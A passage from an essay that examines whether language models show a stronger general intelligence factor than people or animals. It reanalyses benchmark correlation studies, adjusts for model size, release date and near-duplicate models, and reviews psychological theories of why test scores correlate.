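The best evidence so far comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, whose image version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with standard benchmarks. In the published scores, it correlated with another image test, a spatial memory task, at about 0.30 for the task's easy version and 0.39 for its hard version. Pairs of written benchmarks correlated at about 0.75. The hard version of the memory task correlated at only about 0.53 with the same task in text form. These estimates are very rough because they come from ten models, and a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

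Still, most models did much worse on images than on text. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on the hard memory task with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. The format made no significant difference to the scores of the eleven people who took the task. The ability to read images could therefore form a group factor in models that has no close equivalent in people. Image matrices did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. The correlation drops to about 0.65 without the top-scoring model. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle images more consistently.

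Even this battery doesn't measure memory the way a battery for humans does. Models received a full record of their earlier moves in the spatial memory task, so they didn't have to remember which boxes they had opened. When people received the same record, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, so much of the task's difficulty for people lay in remembering.

### Three factors in the models of 2023

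*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when a battery includes a very different kind of task. The study analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Most of the tasks were questions or problems to solve, but four measured how well a model predicted or judged raw text, such as tweets and samples of international English.

The mean correlation was 0.56, and the researchers found comprehension, reasoning and language modelling factors. Together, these three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and the largest for 33 percent. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor, but a weaker one than later studies found.

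Training to follow instructions may explain some of the separation. Models with this training tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). A battery made up only of question-answering tasks would not have shown this contrast.

The factor model fitted the data poorly, as one might expect with barely more models than tasks. All the language models date from early 2023 or before, and many could barely do the harder tasks. The result shows that a strong general factor isn't guaranteed in language models, but it is weak evidence about current ones.

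### Similar and varied tasks in pheasants

The pheasants provide a more direct test, because the researchers gave both similar and varied tasks to birds that were apparently from the same flock. On the four colour tasks, parallel analysis supported a single factor. The paper reports that this factor explained 36 percent of the variance, but that figure appears to be the first component's share, which is always at least 25 percent with four tests. The factor loadings imply that the factor explained about 18 percent, and the mean correlation between tasks was 0.13.

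In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, 31 birds took the four colour tasks and five others, in which they had to learn which of two positions held food, remember where food was hidden, peck through paper, catch a mealworm attached to a moving clock hand, and reach into a transparent tube from the side. Across all nine tasks, the first factor explained no more variance than it would in shuffled data. The average correlation between colour tasks was 0.14, almost the same as in the larger sample, while the correlations for the other 30 pairs of tasks averaged zero.

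Eight of the 14 six-task batteries that produced a significant factor included the transparent tube, which always had a strong negative loading. Birds that were good at the other main tasks tended to keep pecking at the tube instead of going around it. Only four of the 84 possible batteries produced a significant factor on which every task loaded positively.

### A misleading figure of 95 percent

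Berriche and colleagues report that the first component explains 95 percent of the variance in their 23 cybersecurity tasks. This figure probably measures something other than the strength of a general factor, although it looks like the clearest case of an extremely strong one in a narrow battery.

The researchers arranged the scores with a row for each task and a column for each model, and standardised the columns. This removes the differences between models in average score but keeps the differences between tasks in difficulty. If all the models score high on factual questions and low on identifying the attackers behind an incident, their columns will be correlated, and the first component will be large even if no model is better than the others overall. To find a general factor, the researchers would have needed to standardise each task across the models.

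Their other results also make a general factor of that strength unlikely. If one factor explained 95 percent of the variance across 23 tasks, the mean correlation between tasks would be about 0.95. But for two pairs of tasks meant to test the same skill, the Kendall correlations between the model rankings were only 0.29 and 0.24, equivalent to Pearson correlations of roughly 0.44 and 0.37. Differences in scoring rules explain much of the disagreement within these pairs.

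### How much of the gap each correction closes

The table compares Ilić and Gignac's models with people. The ranges cover human means of 0.4 and 0.475 and both ways of correcting the model correlations. The rows for verbal tests use 0.575, the midpoint of the 0.55 to 0.60 that Ilić and Gignac report for the Wechsler scales.

| Comparison | Models | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.475 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
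| Both corrected for error | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Eight model tests without near-duplicates | 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.475 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Eight model tests, both corrected for error | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Only verbal tests for people | 0.73 | 0.575 | 0.15 |
| Only verbal tests for people, both corrected for error | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

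Measurement error accounts for between 0.05 and 0.11 of the gap. Removing near-duplicates closes about 0.08 of it, though some of that is due to less reliable tests. Together, the two adjustments close between a third and a half of the gap.

Limiting people to verbal tests has a larger effect, narrowing the gap by 0.10 to 0.18 on its own. The gap almost disappears if the verbal subtests also have a reliability of only 0.75 to 0.80. With the manual's average reliability of 0.88, a gap of about 0.10 to 0.15 remains. Much of the difference between models and people may therefore arise because the models took mostly written tests, while the people also had to handle shapes, remember sequences and work at speed.

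The gap between people and animals is about 0.2 to 0.3 before correcting for measurement error. This error could account for the whole gap, but the available estimates of repeatability are too imprecise to show whether it does.

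## How the mix of test-takers affects the comparison

Measurement error and the choice of tests account for part of the gap between language models and people, but the samples of test-takers also differ. A leaderboard may list a model with under a billion parameters beside one more than a hundred times larger, or a model from 2023 beside one from 2026. Psychologists usually adjust human scores for age, but leaderboard scores aren't adjusted for a model's size or release date. Larger and newer models tend to do better on every test, which raises all the correlations between tests.

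### How pooling raises correlations

Suppose children aged six and sixteen take the same two tests. Within each age group, the tests correlate at c. If we rescale both tests so that the variance within an age group is 1, their covariance (how far the scores vary together) is also c. Pooling the two groups adds some variance, s, to each test. If the older children are equally far ahead on both tests, it adds the same amount to the covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so it becomes

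pooled correlation = (c + s) / (1 + s)

For two groups of equal size that differ by d standard deviations, s is d²/4. If the sixteen-year-olds scored four standard deviations higher on both tests, s would be 4, and a correlation of 0.4 within each age group would rise to (0.4 + 4)/(1 + 4), or 0.88, when the groups were combined. Two tests that were uncorrelated within each age group would correlate at 0.80.

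The effect is smaller in samples of adults, but still large enough to matter. In *White Matter Integrity Is Associated With Intraindividual Variability in Neuropsychological Test Performance*, healthy older adults' scores for memory and for executive function (skills such as planning and switching between tasks) correlated at 0.62. Both scores were lower in older participants (correlations with age of −0.58 and −0.51). Holding age constant lowers the correlation between the two scores to about 0.46.

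### Language models with and without differences in size

Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size. He analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. He used their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose creators had picked tasks on which no language model had yet outperformed the average human rater. The 19 tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas, and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce.

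The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. He subtracted these predictions from the scores and correlated what was left. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

Rearranging the pooling formula shows how much variance size must have added:

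s = (0.64 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44

Size would then account for 0.44/1.44, or 31 percent, of the variance in a typical task. This is consistent with the fitted curves, which explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variance, depending on the task.

With 19 tests, a mean correlation of 0.64 means that the first component explains at least 66 percent of the variance. Removing the effect of model size lowers the mean correlation to 0.48 and the minimum to 51 percent. A human battery of the same length, with a mean correlation of 0.4 to 0.475, would have a minimum of 43 to 50 percent. For these models and tasks, removing the effect of size therefore eliminates most of the difference between models and people.

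Kearns also gives the largest eigenvalue before and after the adjustment, 11.70 and 9.34. Dividing these by the 19 tests gives shares of 62 and 49 percent. Both eigenvalues are too low to come from the rank correlations, whose means of 0.64 and 0.48 require at least 12.5 and 9.6 (1 + 18 × the mean). They come from a parallel analysis of the scores and of what remained after the adjustment, so they may reflect ordinary correlations, which would average at most 0.59 and 0.46. The first component's share falls by a similar amount either way, about 12 points instead of 15.

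### Whether the general factor is only a proxy for size

Kearns argues that the general factor in language models mostly reflects model size. In a factor model that left out size, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variance, and size explained 47 percent of the differences in language models' scores on that factor. He then rescaled the task scores to account for guessing and the S-shaped effect of size, and added size to the factor model. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors that accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance.

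However, this change seems to come from the new scale. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three main factors had almost the same shares as when he included it, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. His model also allows the factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy. Zhu at first read the thesis as showing that correcting for size lowered the dominant factor's share from 72 to 41 percent, but later called that reading mistaken.

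The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence for an effect of size, but a substantial general factor remains after adjusting for size. Some of the drop may be due to random error in the models' scores. The adjustment removes real differences between models but leaves this error, which then makes up more of the remaining variance. If error was 10 percent of the variance before the adjustment, it would be about 14 percent afterwards.

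Model size probably had a smaller effect in Ilić and Gignac's sample. Kearns reports that size explained 25 percent of the variance in their general factor, while Zhu cites a correlation of about 0.6, which would imply 36 percent. The factor accounts for 66 percent of the variance in the tests. If size affects the tests only through this factor, it accounts for 16 to 24 percent of their variance, and removing its effect would lower the mean correlation from 0.73 to between 0.65 and 0.68, still well above the human figure.

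It is also debatable whether a fair comparison should adjust for model size at all. Kearns treats size as a design choice that researchers should separate from ability. But size may be more like brain volume than a child's age. Brain volume correlates with g in people, as Banerjee and colleagues note, and psychologists don't normally adjust test scores for it. However, brain volume varies far less among adults than parameter counts do among these models. The unadjusted correlation describes the models people compare on leaderboards, while the adjusted one describes how models of similar size differ.

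### Removing the time trend

Krakauer adjusted for release date instead. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, mostly from their developers' own reports. Only 42 percent of the cells in his table have a score, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks as new ones appear. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 percent of the variance.

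To remove the time trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept each model's distance from the line. The share of variance explained by date alone ranged from 47 percent for school mathematics to 72 percent for graduate-level science. In the adjusted scores, the first component's share fell to 77 percent and the mean correlation was 0.71. All ten correlations remained positive, and parallel analysis still supported one factor.

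Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an unadjusted mean of 0.82, which comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component that accounts for 90 percent of the variance in five benchmarks implies a mean correlation of about 0.875, so removing the trend lowered the mean by more than his comparison suggests. By the pooling formula, date would account for 57 percent of the variance in a typical benchmark, which is within the range he found.

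The table shows the effect of each adjustment. Values marked "about" are calculated from other published figures.

| Test-takers | Adjusted for | Mean correlation before | Mean correlation after | Added variance (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults, two scores | Age | 0.62 | about 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Kearns's models | Size | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Ilić and Gignac's models | Size | 0.73 | about 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
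| Krakauer's models | Release date | about 0.875 | 0.71 | 1.3 |

The adjusted figures for language models, from 0.48 to 0.71, are all at or above the human range of 0.4 to 0.475. The highest figure is also the least certain because it comes from only 19 models. With a sample that small, a single correlation of 0.71 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.36 to 0.88.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

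The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a rise and fall of the general factor. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
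| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the factor was strongest when every laboratory took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and that it weakened as laboratories specialised in different ways, for example by training models to reason at length before answering or to use software tools.

The samples are too small to establish this. The rise depends on three models and the last part of the fall on four. Even the middle two periods are hard to tell apart. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 among seven models has one from about −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging six pairs reduces the uncertainty only a little because the pairs all involve the same few models.

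On the five core benchmarks, the first component's share similarly fell from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each. The second period lasted about a year, twice as long as the third, so it contains more of the progress over time that raises correlations. Krakauer argues that time can't explain the fall, because the models within a period appeared only months apart, but his trend lines show scores rising in a year by 9 points on general knowledge and 34 points on competition mathematics.

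The models may also have become more alike in overall ability. If general ability varies less while the differences specific to each benchmark stay the same, every correlation falls. A drop from 0.90 to 0.73 would require the spread in general ability to shrink by only about 45 percent. This is plausible, because average scores on the five core benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, and models near the maximum can't differ much. Krakauer warns that a benchmark loses its value for this kind of analysis once top models score above 90 percent.

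Krakauer found no comparable fall when he added models one at a time in order of release. The first component's share of the four benchmarks peaked at 95.5 percent in early 2024 and was still 93.3 percent at the end. He explains that the early models stay in the sample as it grows and mask the later decline. This is another example of pooling, so the evidence for a decline comes only from the small separate groups.

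Larger samples from 2026 don't show a weaker factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that it explained 75 percent of the variance across ten benchmarks, and Zhu found 79 percent across twelve. With only four benchmarks and the same mean correlations, the first component would have explained about 81 and 84 percent, respectively. Those shares are slightly above Krakauer's 80 percent for mid-2024 and far above his 64 percent for the latest models.

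The 2026 samples also mix models of different sizes and release dates. This weakens the comparison, because the mix could hide a decline in the general factor's strength among models released at the same time. But Zhu still found a single factor after adjusting for release date.

### Evidence of specialisation

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component from the scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between the five core benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another, such as knowledge at the expense of programming.

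The subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as they do here, removing that component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. A model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so if some are above zero, others must be below. With p benchmarks of equal remaining variance, the mean correlation is −1/(p − 1). For five benchmarks this is −0.25, and Krakauer's value is −0.24.

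The differences between pairs are more informative than the mean. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53, which suggests two group factors. When Krakauer repeated the analysis for separate periods, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13, though he had only seven models in each period.

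Other researchers have found a second dimension in a larger collection of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as "Claudiness", a pattern of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. This is evidence that some models have distinctive strengths, but it doesn't show that these differences are growing.

The best support for Krakauer comes from nine models with scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test. The first component explained 62 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis supported one factor but not a second. Programming correlated with MMLU-Pro at only 0.04. Missing scores are a problem here too, since most of the 39 models lack a result on at least one of the six benchmarks.

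One of the paper's signs of a second factor is partly due to an arithmetic error. For the four latest models, Krakauer lists a second eigenvalue of 1.88. The eigenvalues for four benchmarks must add up to 4, and the first component accounts for 64 percent of that, or 2.56, so the second eigenvalue can be at most 1.44. The listed values seem to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. Correcting this lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.88 to 1.41 for the latest period and from 1.24 to 0.83 for the earliest. It therefore exceeds 1, the laxer cutoff, in one period instead of two.

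### Weaker correlations among abler people

If the general factor (g) weakens as models improve, that would resemble a long-disputed finding in people. In 1927, Spearman proposed that tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability, a pattern psychologists call the law of diminishing returns. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes the usual explanation, which is that g contributes less to narrower abilities such as working memory at higher levels of general ability, so those abilities differ more from one another within the same person.

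One of the larger studies divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a test of verbal reasoning. Across seven other tests, the first component explained 43.6 percent of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2 percent among the high scorers, according to *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*. This implies mean correlations between the tests of about 0.34 and 0.26. The share was also higher among low scorers when the children were divided by spatial ability (by 6.7 percentage points) or numerical ability (by 5.3 points).

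The results are less clear in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007), which analysed four tests taken by British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, in samples of between about 800 and 4,000 children. Arden and Plomin split each sample at the median of the test with the highest loading, then compared how much variance the first component of the other three tests explained in each half. It explained more in the less able half at every age, but the difference was mostly not significant after age 7.

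*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. It supported the law overall, but *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* points out that only slightly more than half of the studies directly confirmed it. The latter paper also calls the effect weak and cites criticism that the meta-analysis left out recent studies with newer statistical methods.

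The choice of groups and tests may explain some of the positive results. Fogarty and Stankov (1995) object in *Challenging the “Law of Diminishing Returns”* that supporting studies tended to compare people with IQs below 78 to much abler groups, using tests that distinguished poorly between people. Detterman and Daniel's results include such a low-scoring group. If a test is too easy for the ablest people, they all score near the maximum, so their scores can't correlate strongly with anything.

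Problems during testing can have the same effect, but through the low scorers. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated scores in which illness, low motivation or trouble with the language affected some people more than others. Someone who is ill will probably do badly on every test, which puts them in the low-scoring group and raises the correlations between tests there. The simulated data showed the pattern Spearman predicted, even though the simulation included no law of diminishing returns.

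Language model scores have both problems. The best models are close to the maximum on older benchmarks, and models that often give answers in the wrong format do badly on many benchmarks at once. A weaker general factor among the best models would therefore be hard to interpret even in a large sample. The effect in humans is also small. In the Irish data, the mean correlations of the two halves differed by about 0.09 at most, compared with a gap of 0.25 to 0.33 between Ilić and Gignac's models and people.

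### Near-copies of the same model

The near-copies on leaderboards are not independent test-takers. Ilić and Gignac filtered them out, but Kearns kept all the models that had complete results.

Near-copies of a model can make the results seem far more certain than they are without making the general factor look stronger. If every model appeared ten times in the table, the correlations would be the same, but the sample would look ten times larger than it was. Parallel analysis would also become too lenient, because it shuffles the scores as if every copy were a separate model.

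The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 entries but only 64 architectures, or basic network designs. If all 4,395 models in his analysis were independent, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.48 would run from about 0.46 to 0.50. With only 64 independent models, it would run from about 0.27 to 0.65. The actual uncertainty is between these two, since models with the same architecture can differ in size and training. Kearns counts even the lowest correlation in his data, 0.11, as significant because the sample is large, but it would not be significant with 64 models.

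Copies can also change the correlations when some models have many more copies than others, because a popular base model then has more influence on the result. Its copies weaken the general factor if they differ mainly because developers trained them for particular tasks. The general factor gets stronger if many copies come from one very weak model and many others from one very strong model.

Zhu tested this by keeping only the best-scoring configuration of each base model. This reduced the number of configurations with complete scores only from 96 to 89, yet the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. The increase suggests that the near-copies had made the factor look weaker, but the share also rose above 90 percent when Zhu kept all 96 configurations and used ranks or rescaled scores. The share comes from a three-factor model, although parallel analysis supported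 just one factor, and it seems to be very sensitive to the details of the analysis.

### Individuals of one species or many species

The comparison with animals also depends on whether models are more like individuals of one species or like a collection of species. The mean correlation between tasks is 0.185 across individuals of one animal species and about 0.56 across the averages for 62 primate species. The mean for Ilić and Gignac's models is 0.73, which is about 0.55 above the single-species figure but less than 0.2 above the primate figure.

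In some ways, language models resemble members of one species. Nearly all use the same general type of neural network, the Transformer, and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. But they differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, and developers change the design from one generation to the next. Krakauer notes that human test-takers come from a natural population, whereas developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones. Kearns doubts that models form a stable population, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and the range of models changes quickly.

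Among primates, a general factor seems to matter much more for differences between species than for differences within one. Using estimates of general ability to predict which of two tamarins did better on a task gave the right answer 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for pairs of primate genera. Banerjee and colleagues note that many of the tasks in the two studies were similar. If the tasks were also about equally noisy, general ability must vary much more among the genera than among individual tamarins.

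These percentages understate the contrast, because each estimate of general ability partly reflects the task it is used to predict. Even if the eleven tasks were unrelated, the average score would pick the better of two animals on any one task about 60 percent of the time. The tamarins' 64.5 percent is only slightly higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a rate of 85 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 between general ability and a typical task. This correlation is probably a little too high for the same reason, but it is close to the average loading of 0.81 in Ilić and Gignac's models.

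A strong factor across species may have a different cause from one within a species. Banerjee and colleagues studied a single species partly because correlations across species could be spurious. For example, species that are good with their hands or used to people might do better on many tasks without being better at learning or reasoning. The near-copy problem also arises in biology, since closely related species inherit many of the same traits from a common ancestor.

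Most leaderboards contain both kinds of variation. Versions of one base model are a little like members of a species, while separately developed base models are more like different species. The closest animal equivalent is a sample like the one Amici and colleagues used, which included several individuals from each of seven species.

Neither animal figure is therefore exactly comparable to a leaderboard figure. The within-species average of 0.185 is the right comparison for the human figure, because both describe individuals of one species. To compare language models on the same terms, researchers would need many separately trained models of similar size and age. Krakauer's separate periods come closest to matching models by age, but each contains at most eight models and doesn't control for size.

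## Why scores on different tests correlate

Mixing models of different sizes, people of different ages or animals of different species raises the correlations between test scores, but people's scores also correlate when everyone tested is the same age. Psychologists have four main explanations. A single capacity could affect every score. Alternatively, tests could draw on overlapping sets of small processes, abilities could help one another grow, or many tests could depend on the same few control processes. All four can produce the correlations found in people and in language models, but the difference in strength between the two sets of correlations would mean something different under each explanation.

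### A single capacity

Spearman explained the general factor as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a leading later defender of the general factor, proposed that it reflects a property of the whole brain, such as the speed of mental operations, rather than an ability that people use, like memory or perception.

If one such cause accounts for all the correlations in a battery and affects every test equally, its correlation with each test is the square root of the mean correlation between tests. That is 0.69 for people (mean correlation 0.475) and 0.85 for the language models Ilić and Gignac studied (mean correlation 0.73). The higher figure would mean that the cause varies more among models than among people, or that everything else affecting the scores varies less. It would not mean that models have more of the capacity.

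Jensen's version, in which people differ in overall speed, is easier to defend than a general ability. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) points out that brain damage can impair spatial abilities and leave verbal ones intact, or the reverse, which would be surprising if people used the same ability for both. But an injury can destroy one ability even if differences in speed explain why healthy people who are good at one task tend to be good at others.

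Kovacs and Conway also cite the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. Scores on reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by two or three points in half a century. If a single capacity had risen, it should have produced large gains on all these tests. But this is weak evidence about the correlations between tests, which depend only on differences among people within a generation.

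A bigger problem is that nobody has found the cause. One promising candidate, the condition of the brain's white matter, explains only about 10 percent of the variance in the general factor. Very simple mental tasks each correlate with IQ at no more than about 0.30. A review cited by Kovacs and Conway concluded that these tasks don't correlate with one another, which we would expect if the general factor had several independent sources. Tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, correlate with IQ at up to 0.80, but these tests themselves involve several processes.

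### Many small processes

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that every pair of tests can correlate without any cause common to them all. Suppose you throw some dice and add them up, then leave a few on the table, throw new dice alongside them and add up again. Over many repetitions, the two totals correlate because they share some dice. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of dice in the two totals. Two of Thomson's imaginary tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, so they correlated at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

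Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards only one test and none counted towards more than five. All 45 correlations were still positive, ranging from 0.03 to 0.87. Their average was about 0.17, close to the pooled animal figure of 0.185. Thomson and his students then threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed the check that Spearman used to detect a general factor. This showed that Spearman's calculations could not establish general ability, but Thomson stressed that it didn't disprove general ability either.

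Thomson had arranged these overlaps by hand, but random ones also work. Suppose the mind has N small processes that vary independently and by the same amount, and each test draws at random on a fraction f of them. Each test then uses about fN processes, and two tests share about f²N. Dividing the shared number by the number each test uses gives

expected correlation = f²N / fN = f

If two tests use different fractions of the processes, f₁ and f₂, their expected correlation is √(f₁f₂), which Tredoux (2025) also derives in *A Gaggle of g's*. If the fractions are equal, and leaving measurement error aside, the human correlation of 0.475 requires each test to use 47.5 percent of the processes, and the language model correlation of 0.73 requires 73 percent. In a battery of twelve tests, all twelve would then share only about 0.013 percent of the processes at the human figure and 2.3 percent at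 the language model figure.

Under this explanation, a stronger general factor in models would mean that each benchmark uses a larger fraction of the processes that vary between models. This could be because the benchmarks are more complex than human tests or because the models have fewer distinct processes, but the correlations alone can't show which.

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi simulated a version of this model with eleven tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In the first run, a single factor described 48 percent of the variance, although only three abilities affected all eleven tests. The average over a thousand runs was 29 percent. He thinks the model's biggest weakness is that its simulated scores fit a single factor too well. Scores from real batteries such as the Wechsler scales don't fit one well, and neither did Ilić and Gignac's data, so the overlap between tests can't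 be completely random in people or in language models. Some tests, such as those of knowledge and reading, must share more processes than others.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, showed that statistics cannot distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) fits Thomson's model to two data sets and describes it and Spearman's as radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a short research note, suggests, only as an idea for future work, that the full pattern of scores might distinguish the models where correlations can't.

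Supporters of g have other objections. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three from Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few processes.
- Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
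- Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment. If tests shared many processes, it should affect many tests at once.

The first two objections assume that we can tell from a test's content which processes it involves, which is doubtful. The third objection is harder to answer.

Tredoux objects instead that if any process can contribute to any test, each process is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed what he set out to explain. Thomson also had to specify how much of the mind each test uses, and this fraction plays the same role as a loading on g. That is a fair reply to Thomson's later claim that chance alone produces the general factor, but his explanation still has different consequences from one based on g. If Thomson is right, two people with equally high scores may be strong in mostly different processes, and improving one process would help only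 on the tests that use it.

### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops, because each helps the others grow. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. They called this mutualism and borrowed its equations from biologists' models of species that benefit one another.

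In their model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Setting the growth to zero gives its final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. In the main simulation there were 16 abilities, everyone had the same M of 0.05, and the limits were independent of one another. A person with a high limit for memory ended up with a better memory, which slightly improved the other 15 abilities, and these then improved one another. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the correlations well. When abilities helped others in the same group more than those outside it, the simulation also produced group factors.

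Small differences in M have large effects on the correlations because an ability that helps others grow is helped by them in return. With 16 equally linked abilities, a correlation of 0.475 requires an M of 0.049, and a correlation of 0.73 requires an M of 0.056. At an M of 0.067, growth would never level off. The table compares what the first three explanations require, ignoring measurement error.

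| Test-takers | Mean correlation | Single cause: its correlation with each test | Shared processes: fraction each test uses | Mutualism: value of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.185 | 0.43 | 18.5% | 0.035 |
| People | 0.475 | 0.69 | 47.5% | 0.049 |
| Language models | 0.73 | 0.85 | 73% | 0.056 |

A difference of only about 15 percent in how much abilities help one another could therefore produce a gap of 0.25 between language models and people. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) treats g in this model as an index with no causal role, much as the cost of living summarises prices without setting them.

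Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested mutualism on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. If mutualism is right, the general factor should become stronger during childhood. Its strength, measured by omega hierarchical, rose only weakly until about age ten, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests between age groups. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations.

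The test may have started too late. In one of van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, with a higher M, the first eigenvalue peaked before average ability began to rise, so most of the increase could happen before children are old enough for such tests. Gignac published a second argument against mutualism in 2016, based on the correlations that remain between group factors after accounting for g. *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016) reports simulations in which that argument's main premise was wrong.

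Van der Maas and colleagues, who proposed mutualism, acknowledge that it has trouble explaining why tests with higher loadings on g also tend to be more heritable. To reproduce this pattern, they had to let the genetic influences on different abilities correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09, which brings back a little of the common cause that the model was meant to replace.

### A shared bottleneck

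Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlap but are more specific about what overlaps. They argue that most tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and suppressing an obvious but wrong answer, along with processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material.

They also replace Thomson's addition with multiplication. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for poor executive control. Suppose a person has a 90 percent chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50 percent chance of managing the executive part. The chance of solving the puzzle is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50 percent. Poor executive control would also limit the person's score on verbal puzzles, so both scores would be low.

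Experiments on "goal neglect" show how this can happen. People watched two streams of letters and digits and had to read out the letters from one side, switching sides when a symbol signalled a switch. Some kept ignoring the symbol even though they could repeat the instructions correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the mean on a test of fluid reasoning did this, but it was very rare among those who scored above the mean.

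Under this explanation, the strength of the general factor depends on how many test-takers the bottleneck limits. Kovacs and Conway compare this to a reasoning puzzle with coloured shapes. Everyone needs colour vision to solve it, but colour vision doesn't explain any differences in scores among people who all see colours well. It could explain a lot in a group with poor colour vision. Executive processes should similarly matter less in abler groups. This would account for Spearman's law of diminishing returns, although the evidence for that law is mixed.

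A stronger general factor in language models could reflect failures that lower scores on many tests, such as misreading instructions or giving answers in the wrong format. If developers fixed these failures in every model, average scores would rise and the general factor would probably weaken.

Vocabulary tests are a problem for this theory because they have some of the highest loadings on g, yet recalling what a word means takes little executive control. Sarraf and colleagues discuss this puzzle in a 2026 paper and propose two general factors. One is a real cause, made up of working memory, reasoning and other control processes, and the other is a by-product of the many processes involved in acquiring knowledge. Four genetic studies showed the pattern they expected, but only weakly. If they are right, the common-cause and by-product explanations can both be true, and the percentage for g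 could include some of each.

### Possible causes in animals

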